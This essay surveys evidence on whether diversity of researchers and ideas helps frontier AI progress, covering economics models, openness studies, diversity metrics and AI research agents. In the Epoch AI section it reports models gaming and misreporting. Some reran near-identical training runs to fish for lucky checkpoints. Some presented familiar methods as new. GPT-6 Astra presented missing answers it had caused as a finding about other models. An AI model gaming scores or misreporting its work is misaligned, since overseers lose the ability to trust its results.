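Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in a 2004 paper, which reported that diverse groups of problem solvers can outperform groups of the most able. In their simulation, a solver looks for the highest number on a ring of positions filled with random values from 0 to 100. Each solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, used in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. One with steps of 3, 5 and 1 looks three places ahead and moves there if the number is higher. It then does the same with five places and one, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps helps. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck.

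In one set of trials, the ten best solvers reached an average of about 92.6, while ten chosen at random reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in 2014. The theorem assumes that for any answer short of the best possible, someone in the population can improve it. A large enough random group will then include whoever is needed and always reach the best answer, while the group of "best" solvers is in effect made up of copies of one solver who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson argued that the assumptions already contain the conclusion, so the theorem offers no evidence about real teams. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which programmers have long used to keep searches from getting stuck.

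Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found a limit that is more relevant here. When the numbers on the ring are random, skill at one problem does little to predict skill at the next. When they made neighbouring values similar, skill carried over between problems, and groups of the best solvers often won.

AI research includes both kinds of problem. People who programmed attention for the last Nvidia chip have an advantage in programming it for a new one. Experts in making attention fast had no such advantage in finding a replacement for it. The theory therefore supports using specialists for problems like the first and a variety of researchers for problems like the second.

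### Academic freedom and open mice

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008) compared universities and companies in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*. In their model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product. A company can order a scientist to work on the next stage, but has to pay extra because scientists like to choose their own problems. A university pays less and accepts that some of them will work on something else. Let p be the chance that directed work completes a stage, V the value of completing it, and z the extra pay for doing a task the scientist would not have chosen. Control is worth paying for when

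p · V > z

Suppose p = 10% and control costs the company z = $50,000. If completing an early stage is worth V = $200,000, control gains the company only $20,000, which is less than it costs. Near the end, where V might be $5 million, control gains the company $500,000, which is well above the cost. Early research therefore belongs in universities and late research in companies.

Freedom helps in the basic model because it lowers costs. A scientist who uses it to work on something else adds nothing to the original line of research. The model may also help explain why companies now do so much early AI research. Even a small gain in efficiency can save millions of dollars on a large training run, so V is high for an idea far from being a product.

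Fiona Murray, Aghion, Dewatripont and two colleagues then looked for evidence that openness makes research more varied. *Of Mice and Academics*, a 2009 working paper published in a journal in 2016, concerns genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled two important technologies: Cre-lox, which lets researchers switch genes off in particular tissues, and OncoMouse, which makes mice prone to cancer. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that made it much easier for academics to use and share these mice.

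Murray and colleagues tracked citations to the papers that first described the mice covered by the agreements, before and after access changed, and compared them with citations for other engineered mice whose terms of access had stayed the same. Easier access increased both the amount and the variety of follow-on research on the newly opened mice. Most of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not used those mice before, and from papers with new keywords.

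This is the best causal evidence that openness widens research. A mouse is a reasonable analogy for an open-weight model, since both are tools for experiments. But the agreements removed a legal barrier, whereas many AI researchers lack the chips to run the largest models even when the weights are free. The study also counted new research directions without measuring whether they produced better results than the old ones.

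Openness can therefore increase or reduce the variety of research. Sharing a tool lets more kinds of people experiment, as it did with the mice, but if they share every result at once, they can all reach the same conclusion too early, as in Zollman's simulations.

### Measuring the variety of AI research

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure the variety of AI research directly in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* They used software to identify the topics of AI papers on arXiv, the main site for preprints, and calculated diversity in several ways. One of them, the Rao–Stirling index, is

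D = Σ d(i, j) · p(i) · p(j)

where p(i) is the share of research on topic i, d(i, j) is the distance between topics i and j, and the sum covers every ordered pair. Suppose a field is split evenly between two ways of training Transformers, at a distance of 0.1. Its index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If it were split evenly between Transformers and a very different method at a distance of 0.9, the index would be 0.45. Both fields have two equally popular topics, but the second is nine times as diverse.

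Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020, although the number of papers was rising fast. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and received more citations. Companies specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, while universities did more research on other methods, health and the social effects of AI.

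This partly supports the optimists' claim that outsiders explore more widely. Research on health applications raises the diversity index without improving frontier models. The topics are also so broad that FlashAttention and linear attention, which are very different ideas, would probably fall under the same one. Finally, the data predate ChatGPT.

Rajiv Movva and colleagues studied 16,979 papers about language models that appeared up to 2023, a period that includes the start of the boom in this research. Half of the first authors in 2023 had come from fields of computer science other than language processing. Companies' share of the papers had fallen, largely because Google and other big firms were publishing less. Both changes should favour variety. But when universities and companies worked together, their topics resembled those of company research, so collaboration did little to combine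 the two kinds of work.

A growing field doesn't necessarily produce more new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that in years when a field published more, citations went disproportionately to already famous papers, and new papers were less likely to become influential. They suggest that readers faced with too many papers fall back on well-known ones. The surge of AI papers since 2023 could have the same effect.

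### Same models, same benchmarks

Outside groups clearly copy one another a lot. In the toy model's terms, the reasoning papers that relied on one Qwen model and the Parameter Golf entries that mostly used Muon are closer to a few attempts than to hundreds.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues measured the same habit in the choice of test data. Within most kinds of task, research was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions, including universities and large companies, accounted for more than half of the uses they recorded.

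Several groups often make the same discovery at once, which is another sign of crowding. This happened with position interpolation, the length bias in GRPO and the gated delta rule. Once a problem becomes popular, outsiders and companies seem to try much the same things.

Common tools have advantages too. Researchers need a shared benchmark, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to tell which of two methods is better, and they can pursue very different ideas on the same test. But a test can favour one kind of idea, as the speedrun favours optimizers that work quickly. Having several tests with different biases, such as contests with long runs or unusual data, would help.

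Outside groups seem to differ mostly in which problems they work on. Barnett's academic techniques range from a way to build tokens to a scheduling method for simulating combustion, and no single company would have been working on all of those. An extra outside group working on an already popular problem probably adds little.

### Can a lab get its variety from AI agents?

A frontier lab might no longer need outsiders if it could run thousands of AI agents, each trying a different idea. The best figures on how a lab uses such agents come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of that rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success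 Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are mostly tasks within someone else's project. The evidence on where ideas come from is thinner and is changing fast. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees at OpenAI credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over them in ideas.

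Epoch AI tested originality more directly by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had invented this method recently, and neither model had seen it.

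Adjusted for running time, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was 15% of the human method's, apparently from reusing existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 wrote in its notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also presented familiar methods as new in their reports. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had evidently learned about the human method in training and rebuilt part of it.

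The comparison holds the models to a high standard, because a published method is a human success and most human attempts also fail. It covers only one problem and a handful of models. Still, the result is relevant to variety, because the models stayed close to existing methods when asked for something new.

Tests of ordinary research work gave similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any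 task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

### Thousands of copies of one researcher

Agents also differ from a crowd of people in that most of them are copies of the same model, so their ideas tend to repeat. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Expert reviewers rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. But after 43 researchers spent months carrying out ideas from both sources in a follow-up study, ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human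 ones. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions, so buying agents from several suppliers may not add much variety.

Generating many ideas can make up for a lot of repetition among them. With 200 distinct ideas, each with a 2% chance of success, the toy model gives a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. But generating more ideas doesn't help with those an AI model would never propose, and every idea has to be tested. Testing 200 ideas, with the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI allowed for each, would cost $1.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Few university groups could afford that, though a frontier lab easily could.

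Chips may already be the limit on research inside OpenAI. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If that reading is right, agents are producing much more code without testing many more ideas. However, each experiment might have become larger or better chosen, which the count would not show.

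All of these limits are likely to change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Mathematics also shows how much AI can do when answers are easy to check. OpenAI released a large set of new results in October, many with formal proofs, although The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A formal proof can't show that a new training method works, so someone has to train models with it, and the early tests can mislead.

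For now, AI agents reduce the value of outsiders who would try obvious variations on a known method. They are a poorer substitute for people who would pursue ideas that models rate as unpromising. The delta rule, for example, seemed unpromising for years.

### Autoresearch, and what outsiders may use agents for

Outside researchers also have agents that can run experiments. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small open program that lets an agent improve the training of a language model on a single GPU. The agent edits the training code, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. It can run about 100 experiments overnight.

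Karpathy left an agent working on a small model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also worked on a model twice as deep, where combining them cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The result was useful because Karpathy had already tuned that code by hand for a long time, and it cost very little money.

The changes were modest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, lists adjustments to AdamW's constants, the addition of a missing multiplier in the attention layers and even a different random seed, which improves a score only by luck. Karpathy said the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)" and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The procedure also works against bold changes, because it discards any change that makes the model worse at first and its five-minute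 training runs are too short to show benefits that come late in training.

Cheap agents could therefore let thousands of outsiders run experiments while leading them all to similar ones. A 2026 *Nature* study of natural scientists by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, covering 41 million articles, suggests that this is a real risk. Scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. The tools were mostly older kinds of AI, which work best where there is already plenty of data, so agents could have a different effect.

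Outsiders also pay list prices to use agents, which OpenAI does not. At those prices, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, and EconoTimes reports $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Five outside researchers using agents at the median rate would spend $2.8 million over 230 working days, about as much as Ai2 spent on training Olmo 3.

Closed models also have legal limits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers from using the service to develop competing models. These terms probably won't affect a student who wants a faster speedrun, but it is less clear how they apply to a group that trains a whole language model in public and has an agent write the code. Labs can also use their newest agents before anyone else can buy them. Open-weight agents such as Kimi K3.1 Pro avoid most of these problems, which gives outside groups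 another reason to want strong open-weight models.

### What a direct test would need

No study has yet measured how research diversity affects the capability of frontier models. Klinger and colleagues measured diversity but not its effects, Murray and colleagues studied research on mice rather than AI, and Barnett counted successful techniques but not failed ones. The evidence that variety helps frontier AI consists of theory and a few good examples.

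A direct test of what variety adds would need to measure how much methods differ, which topic counts don't do. It would have to include failed attempts, since publications alone don't show whether a field tried three things or a hundred. It would also need a common measure of success, such as the compute-equivalent gain at several model sizes.

The hardest part of measuring what variety adds is changing variety without also changing money or talent. A funder could do this by giving 500 teams the same amount of compute and randomly assigning them to 20 pools of 25. In ten pools, the teams would choose their own approaches. In the other ten, a coordinator would make sure that no two teams tried the same thing. The funder would then compare the best result from each pool, because the average is a poor measure of the value of variety. The 500 teams would therefore provide only 20 data points.

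The computing would cost far less than the teams' salaries. At 10^21 FLOP per team, slightly more than the first FlashAttention experiments took, each team would need about 700 hours on one H100. At $2 an hour, that comes to $700,000 for all 500 teams. Testing each pool's winner with 100 times as much compute would add about $2.8 million.

Such a trial could show whether variety produces better methods. To show that variety advances the frontier, we would also need to know which methods the closed labs adopted and how much they gained from them. The labs might tell an outside auditor in confidence, as Anthropic did when it showed METR evidence it would not publish. The trial would also have to run for a long time, since DeltaNet would have looked like a failure in a three-year trial that began in 2021.
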